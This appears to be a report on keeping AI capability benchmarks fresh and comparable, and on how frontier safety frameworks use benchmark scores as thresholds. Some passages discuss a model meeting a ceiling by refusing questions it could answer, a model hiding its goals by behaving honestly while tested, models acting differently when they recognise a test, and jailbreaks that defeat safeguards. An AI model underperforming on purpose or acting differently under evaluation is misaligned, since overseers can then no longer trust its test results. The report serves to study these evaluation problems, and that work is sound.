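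FrontierCyber's challenges have no known human solution that could be timed, because nobody planted the flaws or knows in advance how to break in. Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the system's complexity, its defences and how closely researchers have already examined it. After the runs, it corrects these predictions using the attacks that models found. Relying on estimates of difficulty makes a single result hard to interpret, so Irregular draws its conclusions from results across the whole set.

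### Sealing the test environment

The safest way to hide the answers from an agent is to keep them off its computer. In *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, the environment contains only the files the agent needs, and the benchmark adds the tests and reference solutions after the agent has stopped. A tester should also reset the environment between runs, or one attempt may leave clues for the next.

Web access is a harder choice. Gekker and colleagues note that real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may underestimate the danger. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on public hacking challenges, Wallace and colleagues allowed browsing but blocked every website that o3 listed as having solutions or source code for the challenges. They also blocked any page that contained a flag or, in most cases, a challenge's name. They saw no cheating in the hacking challenges. For ProtocolQA, they blocked sources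 such as a large online collection of protocols.

Leaving the web open didn't help much, however. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of hacking runs, and it found something useful online in only 4%. For a model like that, a sealed environment would have given nearly the same result with less risk. Newer agents may make better use of the web, so testers could run private tasks with and without web access and compare the scores.

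The tester must also decide how much effort to allow. DeepMind gave Gemini 30 commands per challenge. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks so that it can compare models over time. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time too. The grader had correctly marked the earlier failures, but they would have been poor evidence that the model lacked the skill.

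### From single challenges to whole networks

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with many computers, because a single challenge can't show whether a model can carry out a long attack. SpecterOps (2026), a security company, says AISI has credited it with designing and building the ranges. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Counting completed steps gives a model partial credit, which a single flag could not.

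AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be due to chance. The newer version was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

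Failures on a range are harder to interpret than successes. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had failed on Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so its ability to attack the equipment was never properly tested. AISI also notes that when a model stalls, the record of its progress doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. The tester could find out by starting some runs just after the difficult step.

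Even a success supports only a limited conclusion, because the ranges have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but AISI can't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. AISI is now adding monitoring and live defenders to its ranges.

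## How long does a fresh test stay fresh?

A public test may be stale by the time the next model is released. A private test lasts longer, though each use can make it less fresh. Replacing the items makes the test fresh again, but the new edition may be harder or easier than the old one. If it is, a threshold set on the old edition won't mark the same level of capability on the new one.

### How a test ages

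Ageing is the loss of freshness after a test's first use. A finished model's weights don't change, so ageing matters mainly for models trained later and for agents that can search the web.

A test loses its freshness fastest when its makers publish the questions, because people post solutions and discuss the hard ones even if the makers never release the answers. A private test also loses freshness when it is run on a closed model, because the developer receives the questions and the tester can't check whether the developer keeps a promise not to store them.

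Developers can also tune a model towards a test without training on any of its questions. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each of which would average 50% on questions of this kind, and releases the one that scores highest on a 100-question test. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 59, but it would score only about 50 on new questions.

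*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on HumanEval with their scores on newer programming problems and found signs of overfitting. Some models, mostly fine-tuned open ones, did well on HumanEval but poorly on the new problems. Leaked test items could explain this, but so could training on similar exercises. A well-known test format encourages such training, since developers can write any number of examples that resemble it.

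Benchmarks with annual editions show roughly how tests age. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) applied a measure of memorization to such benchmarks. Across six models, its median was 5 to 15 percentage points lower for editions released after a model's training cutoff. These are points on the memorization measure, so they don't show how much ageing raises test scores.

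### Ageing and saturation

A test is saturated when the best models all do so well that it can no longer tell them apart. This can happen to a test that never leaked, simply because models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, combine both effects in a formula for how well an item separates the leading models:

value = φ(θ − *c*) × (1 − *z*).

Here θ is the item's difficulty, *c* is the capability of the leading models, and *z* measures exposure and tuning on a scale from 0 to 1. φ is highest when difficulty matches capability. Saturation is a rise in *c*, and ageing is a rise in *z*. New items of the same difficulty lower *z* but don't change *c*, so an evaluator can tell the two apart by giving a model a new edition of matched difficulty. If the model's score falls, the old edition had aged, and if it stays near the top, the test is saturated.

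*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated. Its saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the scores of the best and fifth-best models, divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the top five models are almost indistinguishable, and 0.7 or above counts as high saturation.

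The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of items instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 85% on a benchmark with 400 items. The index is about 0.8 if the square root, 20, is used, but about 0.01 if all 400 are counted. When they switched to the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the ranking changed little.

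Akhtar and colleagues also found that private tests were about as saturated as public ones. Only four of the 60 tests were private, too few for a firm conclusion. But secrecy can only slow ageing, so it shouldn't stop models that can really do the tasks from saturating a test.

Saturation does less harm to a threshold than to a ranking. If the threshold is 60% and every leading model scores 95%, the test can't rule out the capability in any of them, but it can still show whether a smaller model has reached the threshold. In an Epoch AI podcast, the organisation's head of benchmarking, Greg Burnham, argued that even a test saturated on release is informative, because it shows what models can do. He gave GPQA, written at the end of 2023, as an example of a durable test, which in his view models saturated only about two years later.

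A description of a test's difficulty can go out of date much sooner. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) describes a test of knowledge about Taiwan, built from items at the edge of what models could answer on 24 August 2026. That description held for about six weeks. With newer models included, scores ranged from 0% to 91.6%, with a median of 45.4%. The test still separated strong models from weak ones, but a model with a middling score was no longer among the best. A threshold set relative to the best current models would have gone out of date in the same way, but one based on expert performance would not.

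### Publishing a test and replacing it

Test makers can choose among four broad policies for releasing their items.

| Policy | How the test still ages | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every item secret | Prompts sent to developers; tuning after repeated tests | The makers' account of their methods |
| Publish the items and replace them on a schedule | Exposure from publication until replacement | Every published item |
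| Publish only the program that generates items | Unlimited practice on its output | The program, and past tests if the makers release their settings |
| Publish a sample and hold back the rest | Prompts sent to developers; practice on items like the sample | The sample |

LiveCodeBench, on which the AI company Magic based a capability threshold, follows the policy of publishing problems and replacing them. It takes problems from three websites that hold regular programming contests and labels each with its contest date, so an evaluator can limit a model's score to problems published after its training cutoff. systems-analysis.ru's *LiveCodeBench* gives the sizes and dates of the releases, all of which begin with problems from May 2023.

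| Release | Newest problems | Total problems |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | March 2024 | 400 |
| v2 | May 2024 | 511 |
| v3 | July 2024 | 612 |
| v4 | September 2024 | 713 |
| v5 | January 2025 | 880 |
| v6 | April 2025 | 1,055 |

At first the set grew by about 100 problems every two months, but as of 10 July 2026, the official repository listed no version after v6. The public set therefore has no fresh problems for a model with a training cutoff after April 2025.

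Each LiveCodeBench release also keeps the old problems, so an overall score can hide a weak result on the fresh ones. For a model with a training cutoff at the end of January 2025, only the 175 problems added in v6 are fresh. If the model solves 90% of the older problems and 60% of the fresh ones, it scores 85% on the whole release. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the dates of the problems used.

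Jain and colleagues found sharp drops in some models' scores on problems from LeetCode, one of the three websites. DeepSeek's model did worse on problems published after August 2023, GPT-4o after October 2023 and Codestral after January 2024. If the new problems had become harder, all the models' scores should have dropped at the same time, so the different dates suggest that the models had seen the older problems in training. The size of each drop is uncertain because each two-month window contained only about 40 LeetCode problems, which gives a margin of error of about 15 points for a score of 50%. The same models' scores were much steadier on problems from AtCoder, another of the websites, so exposure may depend on where a problem first appeared.

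*CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) points out that even a reliable update schedule leaves a period when items are both public and in use. LiveBench, a test covering mathematics, coding and other subjects, reduces this problem by holding back its newest questions for a time. The whole set changes every six months, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *LiveBench* page. The earlier paper, *LiveBench*, described monthly updates with all questions public. *CoArena*'s solution is to run each task within minutes of a user writing it, on a platform made by Kovuru and Jannu's company. Users vote on which of two agents did better, so the result is a ranking rather than a score that a threshold could use.

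*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) is completely open, so anyone can repeat a run or inspect a task and its solution. Its makers plan to publish new versions as the old ones become more exposed, but they acknowledge that this reduces exposure without eliminating it.

A test's questions are easiest to replace regularly when other people already produce new ones. Programming contests supply new problems for LiveCodeBench, and hacking competitions could supply them for a test like Cybench. *LiveMathematicianBench* takes questions each month from new mathematics papers. Virology troubleshooting questions have no comparable source, so experts have to write them. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost of replacement to rise as models improve, because fewer people can write questions that are hard enough. They assume this in their model and don't measure it.

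Publishing a program that generates test items avoids some of that cost. The items depend on a starting number, called the random seed, which the makers can keep secret until after the test and then release so that anyone can recreate the items. But a developer can use the same program to make unlimited practice questions, and the test may then measure little more than practice on one pattern. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, the 14 benchmarks built from templates were not significantly more or less saturated than the others.

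### FrontierMath and the price of secrecy

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, makes a small sample public and keeps the rest private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists 350 problems in the original version, 12 of them public. Epoch AI reports that the current version has 338, also with 12 public.

Outsiders can learn from a sample this small what the problems look like, but they can't tell whether exposure has raised the public score. For a model that solves half the problems, the margin of error on 12 items is about 28 points. MASK has 1,000 public examples and 500 private ones, so the margin of error on the gap between its public and private scores would be only about 5 points.

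Whoever holds a private test set has to be trusted, and for FrontierMath that includes OpenAI, which funded the benchmark and commissioned the 300 problems at its core. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these problems and has both the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set. Epoch AI may test any model and publish the results. It acknowledged that it had not explained OpenAI's role clearly enough, which concerned contributors and researchers. In a reply posted under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI added that its contract had limited what it could disclose and that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems.

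Nothing in Epoch AI's account suggests that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders can't confirm that it didn't. Even a developer that kept such a promise could benefit from access by using the problems to choose between versions of a model. Epoch AI can check for an advantage by comparing an OpenAI model's scores on the shared problems and the holdout set. It should do the same with other developers' models, in case one group of problems is harder. The check would still miss a moderate advantage. With 250 shared problems and 50 held back, for example, the margin of error on the gap is about 15 percentage points for a model that solves half of each group.

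Secrecy can also let errors last longer. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, more than 15 months after the date on the original private set. If the problems had been public, more mathematicians could have checked them. But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will check carefully. SWE-bench Verified had been public for 18 months when OpenAI published the audit that found many faulty tasks.

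Other researchers can't repeat a private test without the holder's help. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results on individual items, because overall scores hide problems such as outdated questions. The holder of a private test could do this without revealing the items by numbering them and releasing each model's result on each one. Other researchers could then look for faults, such as a possible error in the answer key when weak models pass an item and strong ones fail it.

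A private test should stay fresh longer than a public one. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that scores on the private set of ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, improved comparatively little between 2019 and mid-2024. The puzzles were also hard for the models of those years, so secrecy may not be the reason.

The case for secrecy is strongest where the test items themselves are hazardous. A mathematics test's makers can publish old problems once they have replaced them, and outsiders can then check the earlier results. A question about making a pathogen more dangerous has to stay secret even after it is retired, because it would be just as useful to an attacker. Publishing a generator for such questions would be even worse. Test makers can eventually publish previously unknown software flaws, but only after the software's developer has fixed them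 and users have installed the fix.

Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping current items in a protected pool under independent control and making the procedures public. For a hazardous biology test, the holder could publish how experts wrote and checked the questions, how often they disagreed and who has had access. A second group of vetted experts would have to inspect the actual questions. A government body such as AISI or CAISI could hold the questions, rather than a company whose models are being tested. But running the test on a closed model would still send the questions to that company unless the two sides agreed on a way to prevent it.

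### Putting a new edition on the old scale

Replacing items reduces contamination but makes scores harder to compare over time, as *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) notes. Changing the scoring rule also makes scores harder to compare, even if the items stay the same. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), on 14 April the organisation changed the human standard for each level from the second-best person to the median person. It also raised the maximum score per level from 1.0 to 1.15 times that standard. An agent that behaved as before could therefore receive a different score.

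To compare two editions, evaluators need something that they have in common. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two kinds of anchor, which are items that appear in both editions and test-takers who take both. Item response theory then estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, makes the chance of a correct answer depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, as Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) explains:

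*P*(correct) = *e*^(θ − *b*) / (1 + *e*^(θ − *b*)).

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. (In Esposito and Zhang's formula, θ is an item's difficulty.) The odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are *e*^(θ − *b*). Raising the difficulty by 0.69 halves these odds.

Suppose a safety framework sets a threshold at 60% on a test's first edition, and the test's makers then replace every item. Three models trained before either edition existed score 50%, 40% and 20% on the first edition and 33%, 25% and 11% on the second. If all the items within an edition are equally difficult, each model's odds of answering an item correctly are half as high on the second edition. The strongest model's odds fall from 1 (50% divided by 50%) to one half (33% divided by 67%).

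If the second edition halves a model's odds of answering correctly, the threshold has to move by the same amount. A threshold of 60% means odds of 1.5, and half of that is 0.75, or a score of 0.75/1.75 = 43%. A new model that scores 50% on the second edition would have scored about 67% on the first, which is above the original threshold. A developer that left the threshold at 60% would conclude that the model was still 10 points short. The error would grow if a third edition halved the odds again.

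| Edition | Score equivalent to the original 60% | First-edition score equivalent to 60% on this edition |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 60% |
| Second | 43% | 75% |
| Third | 27% | 86% |

The three old models faced the same change in difficulty but lost 17, 15 and 9 points, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not properly correct for it.

If the threshold score stays fixed while the test is updated, the capability needed to reach it is likely to rise, because test makers have a reason to make each edition harder. LiveBench adds harder tasks so that it can keep distinguishing between models as they improve. This is sensible for a ranking, but each harder edition would let a more capable model stay below a fixed threshold. An easier edition would trigger safeguards too early.

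Real items vary in difficulty, so evaluators need more data than this example uses. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues) tested fixed parameter calibration on results from about 400 models. This method estimates the difficulty of a set of anchor questions once, then keeps those values unchanged as new datasets are added. Re-estimating everything at each step would shift the scale and make old ability estimates incomparable with new ones. With 100 anchor questions per dataset, predictions of a model's full score were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average.

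Anchors work best if they cover the whole range of difficulty. When Habba and colleagues chose only the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, the errors were substantially larger. They also needed results from dozens of models, and about 100 for one of their two collections of benchmarks. Tests of dangerous capabilities rarely have that much data. Cybench has 40 tasks, and the holder of a private biology test may have results from only a few models. Links between editions of these tests will be less exact, so a score within a few points of the threshold should not count as clearly below it.

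Anchor questions can also carry contamination into a new edition. If they have leaked, recent models do better on them than their ability warrants. The calculation then overestimates both the ability of these models and the difficulty of the new questions they fail. A later model that answers those new questions correctly will get too high an ability estimate, even if it has never seen a leaked question.

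Old models are a safer link if evaluators keep the exact weights and run both editions with the same tools and prompts, without web access. But like the reference models for measuring a fresh-public gap, they may be too weak for the hardest tests. Neither kind of anchor helps if the new edition measures a different skill. For example, a threshold set on a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols doesn't apply to a test of writing them, so the developer would have to set a new one.

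## Which safety frameworks use public benchmark scores?

Few developers use a public benchmark score alone to determine whether a model has reached a capability threshold. xAI came closest in a draft framework of February 2025, but it dropped the draft's capability ceilings six months later. Some developers use scores to decide which models need closer testing. The largest developers treat scores as one piece of evidence when judging what a person could do with the model. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, and most of the other ten companies it covers do not.

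### The ceilings in xAI's draft

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* lists six tests of hazardous knowledge or skill and gives an example ceiling for each. xAI wrote the draft for future models and left the final choice of tests and ceilings to a later version.

The table compares the ceilings with scores that models had already reached. The scores for ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench come from the *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template by METR, which evaluates AI models. The other four come from xAI's draft.

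| Test | Example ceiling | Score already reached |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 15% | 35.4% (best models of January 2025) |
| WMDP, biology questions | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) |
| ProtocolQA | 50% | 73.1% (o1-preview, most common of 32 answers) |
| BioLP-bench | 20% | 33% (o1) |
| Cybench | 30% | 35% (leading model of 2024, ten attempts per challenge) |
| WMDP, cybersecurity questions | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) |

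Existing models had exceeded every ceiling, so the ceilings could not have given early warning of a new danger. If xAI meant the ceilings to apply to a model without safeguards, any competitive new model would probably have exceeded them.

xAI may instead have meant the scores of a model with its safeguards switched on. The draft's wording supports this, because it calls safeguards adequate only if Grok's scores are within the thresholds. But a model can then meet a ceiling by refusing questions it could answer. If it knows 85% of the answers on the biology part of WMDP and refuses a quarter of the questions, it scores about 64%, just under the ceiling.

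Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, also found the draft ambiguous on this point. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, he argues that once a model has a dangerous capability, what matters most is how hard its safeguards are to get around, which a benchmark score with the safeguards on doesn't measure.

xAI also didn't specify in the draft how many attempts a model gets under the 30% ceiling. For the 35% score on Cybench, a challenge counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts.

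xAI might still have released a model that clearly breached a ceiling. It reserved the right to change the tests and ceilings, and it gave the example of a model that could assist cyberattacks but would help defenders more.

### The limits xAI adopted in 2025

xAI had promised an update within three months and published it after six, on 20 August 2025. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) kept VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench as measurements but removed ProtocolQA and all the capability ceilings. It set two numerical conditions for deploying a model:

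- The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. These come from an internal set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- The model must be dishonest on fewer than 1 in 2 examples in MASK, the test of honesty under pressure.

The first condition tests the model's safeguards and the second tests its propensity to lie, so neither limits what the model is able to do. The MASK limit is the only one of the draft's numerical limits on public benchmark scores that remains.

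xAI worked with outside experts to identify critical steps in making biological and chemical weapons, from planning to laboratory methods, and applied filters to conversations about those steps. If the filters are always on, no benchmark score is needed to trigger them, which was a reason to drop the ceilings for biology and chemistry. Other companies made a similar change in 2025. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had stopped claiming that their most powerful models lacked dangerous biology capabilities, and argued instead that safeguards and security would prevent misuse.

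For cyberattacks, xAI still argued that its models lacked the ability. It reported that independent testers had found them less capable than a human professional at realistic attacks that chain many exploits. xAI therefore relied on its basic policy of refusing clearly criminal requests, and gave no Cybench score at which it would do more.

On AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman points out that Grok 4's cyber results were well above the example ceilings in the draft. He suggests that xAI may have decided these tests could no longer provide evidence against dangerous capabilities. He also found that xAI's model card for Grok 4 originally named AISI as the outside tester. xAI removed the name a day or two later without announcing the change, so readers could see xAI's conclusion but not who had done the testing.

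xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept both limits. As in August, xAI wrote that it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks. It also named WMDP scores as an example of the results it would assess before deployment, without saying which score would change the decision.

### Objections to the two limits

In AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman mainly objects that a low rate of lying on MASK is poor evidence that a model won't escape human control. Lying under pressure from a prompt reveals little about whether a model has goals of its own, and a model with hidden goals could answer honestly during testing so that its developer would trust and deploy it. Training a model to do well on MASK would also make its score less meaningful.

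xAI conceded part of this in the framework itself, where it warned that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The objection is strongest against treating a low rate as proof of safety. A high rate is still a bad sign, because it shows that the model will state things it believes to be false.

Stein-Perlman also considers xAI's 50% limit on lying far too high. A response that isn't a lie isn't necessarily honest, because the model may have evaded the question or had no clear belief. Grok 2, for example, was honest in only 14% of cases, and another 23% were neither honest nor lies. A model could meet the limit while lying in 49% of cases, avoiding the question in 37% and being honest in 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied much less often, which shows that a stricter limit was achievable.

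Stein-Perlman objects to the limit on restricted queries because xAI didn't specify whether the test includes jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A low answer rate on a fixed set of questions offers little protection if users can find and reuse one jailbreak that works on most requests. xAI reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful queries, but it complied when Stein-Perlman asked it directly how to make a nerve agent. The model refused by the time he published the post on AI Lab Watch. One request isn't enough to estimate the overall answer rate, but it suggests that xAI's test questions may not have resembled real misuse.

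Stein-Perlman published the post on his site a week after posting it on the forum LessWrong. He wrote then that xAI had not replied and that he had heard no disagreements. The December framework answered none of these objections.

### Two models tested against the MASK limit

xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, within days of adopting the August framework. An addition to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* gives the model's dishonesty rate on MASK as 71.9%, well above the 50% limit. In The Information's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, Rocket Drew reported that company documents showed a violation of the policy. Stein-Perlman, who had pointed it out, accused xAI of trying to break its policy quietly.

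xAI did give reasons for releasing the model. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) judges its overall risk of malicious use and loss of control to be low, because it had safety training and weaker dual-use capabilities than Grok 4. (Dual-use capabilities are those that can serve both harmful and legitimate purposes.) The card also notes that people could use the model as a general chatbot, although xAI intended it for coding. The August framework made no exception to the MASK limit for coding models.

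Grok 4 Fast, released the following month, was a closer case. Microsoft's catalogue page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it doesn't. Only the first is within the limit, and the framework doesn't specify which to use. Even the 47% is close enough to the limit for sampling error to matter, since the margin of error is about 3 points either way if xAI used the 1,000 public MASK examples. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) concludes that the model presents a low overall risk with its safeguards in place.

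The same catalogue page lists Grok 4 Fast's scores as 85.2% on the biology part of WMDP and 30.0% on Cybench. Under the draft's example ceilings, the model would have been far over the WMDP limit and exactly at the Cybench limit, but by then xAI had no limit on either score.

### The version of June 2026

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), effective from 30 June, sets no numerical limit on a model's answers, honesty or capabilities. It names no benchmark, though xAI writes that it may use public and internal ones to measure capabilities relevant to weapons of mass destruction. The framework still uses the name xAI, although SpaceX acquired the company in February 2026 and CNA's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Elon Musk said in May that it would become SpaceXAI.

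xAI now describes a process for reaching a decision. It collects information about each risk, tests the model, works out how harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin of safety. When it assesses whether a model has reached a threshold, it also considers attempts by human experts to make the model misbehave, and how reliable its tests are.

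This gives xAI more evidence than a few benchmark scores would, and is a sensible way to treat a test that may be faulty. But outsiders can no longer check whether a model breaks the policy, because the framework refers to thresholds and risk tiers without defining them. In August 2025, anyone who knew a model's MASK score could see that it broke the policy. Now a model with the same score could be acceptable or unacceptable, depending on how xAI weighs the other evidence.

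xAI gives no reason in the framework for removing the numbers. The law may have made them less attractive. California's Senate Bill 53, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes it, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A breach of a precise limit is easy to prove, so a company that wants to avoid breaking the law has a reason to write its commitments in general terms.

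The European Union's code of practice, by contrast, requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. xAI uses the code's terminology, but its public framework doesn't show how it measures its tiers. It may define them in unpublished documents.

### Scores that trigger closer testing

A score can also determine whether a model needs a fuller assessment. Setting this trigger too low wastes effort on harmless models, but setting it too high is worse because a dangerous model may never get the tests that would reveal the danger.

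Magic, a company that makes coding models, uses LiveCodeBench scores to judge when a model is capable enough to justify checking for dangerous capabilities. LiveCodeBench measures ordinary programming, so a score on it cannot show that a model could carry out a cyberattack or assist with a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Magic's descriptions of such dangers, which the company calls high-level and illustrative. Magic commits to developing detailed tests for them, with expert help, before it deploys frontier coding models.

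METR's template extends this approach to several tests. It is for developers whose models are well behind the leaders and who may not be able to justify expensive testing. The developer fills in a maximum score for each of two groups of benchmarks. One group measures general ability, using benchmarks such as MATH and HumanEval. The other measures skills more directly related to harm, using benchmarks such as ProtocolQA and BioLP-bench for biology, Cybench for cybersecurity, and LiveCodeBench as a sign that a model might automate AI research.

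The template leaves the maximum scores blank but recommends setting them conservatively. The maximums for biology, cybersecurity and AI research should be well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024. A developer can continue with light testing only if its model scores below every maximum and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. Otherwise, it must run more intensive tests and add any safeguards that the results show are needed.

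Requiring every score to be low is cautious, since a low score in mathematics can't offset a high one in biology. It will cause some false alarms, but these lead only to further testing. The condition on training data covers models that the benchmarks could miss, such as a specialised biology model that does badly on general tests but is still dangerous. METR also wants developers to forecast how much more computing power would take a model past the limits, so that they have time to prepare.

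METR suggests that developers publish two scores for a benchmark once they reach the frontier. The first, the early warning threshold, is the score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the dangerous capability. The second, the hazardous capability indicator, is the developer's best estimate of how a model with the capability would score.

Suppose the two numbers are 40% and 70%. A model that scores 30% is below the warning level, while one that scores 55% needs further assessment. A score of 75% would be consistent with the dangerous capability but wouldn't prove that the model has it. Publishing both numbers shows how uncertain the developer is, which readers couldn't see from a single threshold.

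Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a similar first step. Microsoft tests its most advanced models on benchmarks of six general abilities, including scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It runs these tests during and after the first stage of training, again after later training and before deployment, and then at least every six months. Any model that shows "frontier capabilities" gets a deeper assessment, in which Microsoft tests directly for dangerous capabilities and tries to bring out the model's full ability.

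To avoid saturated tests, Microsoft includes a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70% on it. This is the only benchmark percentage in its framework, and it isn't a limit on a model. The framework doesn't specify what score counts as frontier performance, or whether the benchmarks are public.

The 70% rule means that Microsoft has to replace its benchmarks as models improve, so its trigger depends on how a model compares with the best models of the day. This works for finding unusually capable models, but it could miss an average model at a time when average models are already dangerous. Microsoft reduces this risk by also running the first stage on any model that the relevant European, Californian and New York laws cover. It plans to replace the general benchmarks with more direct tests of dangerous capabilities as those tests improve.

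### Comparison with an earlier model

A developer can also use benchmarks to argue that a new model is no more dangerous than an older one. The European code has a category for "similarly safe or safer" models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample framework drawn mainly from the code, has a section with that title. This argument requires a suitable older model for comparison, but not an absolute threshold.

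xAI's case for Grok Code Fast 1 shows what can go wrong. Although it wasn't an application of the European rule, xAI used a comparison in the same spirit when it cited the model's weaker capabilities. According to AI Lab Watch, however, xAI considered Grok 4 strong in biology and chemistry and relied on safeguards to prevent misuse. A somewhat weaker model might still be dangerous without equally good safeguards. The comparison of capabilities therefore supports xAI's conclusion only in combination with evidence that the new model's safeguards work as well as the old one's.

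Comparing each new model with the previous one can also let risk rise gradually. If a developer accepts increases of up to 2 points per release, five releases could add 10 points without any single increase looking important. Comparing every model with the same older model prevents this, provided the benchmark isn't saturated.

### Thresholds written in words

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds by what someone could do with the model. The table summarises the biological and chemical thresholds that *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes from each company's framework as of December 2025.

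| Company and level | Who gets help | What the model enables |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background | Obtaining and using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Anthropic, CBRN-4 | State programmes with moderate resources and expert teams | Much better or faster weapons development |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
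| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone with laboratory tools | An expert creates a highly dangerous new threat, or the model carries out the whole production process |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic has since replaced the version quoted there with version 3.0 of its policy. Google DeepMind updated its framework to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. The new version adds "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains to the existing thresholds, according to a 2025 post that the company later updated (Google DeepMind, 2025).

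Thresholds stated in words describe the harm more directly than benchmark scores do. They also remain meaningful when a test becomes saturated, because the company can replace the test without changing the threshold. But phrases such as "significantly help" leave a lot to judgement, so two careful evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same results.

The frameworks differ partly because they compare a model's help with different baselines. OpenAI's High threshold uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's threshold uses a world without generative AI. Microsoft, which also uses written thresholds in its deeper assessment, considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models.

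Suppose that 10% of novices could complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task using the tools of 2021, 25% could with today's open-weight models, and 30% could with a new model. The new model adds 20 percentage points by OpenAI's comparison, which uses the 2021 tools, but 5 by Microsoft's, which uses today's models. A fixed baseline makes the danger look greater as the technology improves, even if the latest model adds little, while a moving baseline may make each model seem to add little even as the total danger grows. A developer could therefore stay below a written threshold by changing the comparison, without any change in test scores.

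Public benchmarks still provide some of the evidence for these judgements. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* says that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and reported its accuracy on LAB-Bench. The LAB-Bench score was the easiest result for outsiders to compare across models, but the trials were closer to what the CBRN-3 threshold describes.

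Google DeepMind first runs tests designed to give early warning that a model is approaching a threshold. It then assesses the model more widely, identifying risks, analysing capabilities and determining whether the risk is acceptable. It also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, so the threshold's exact position matters less.

### Evidence behind decisions in 2026

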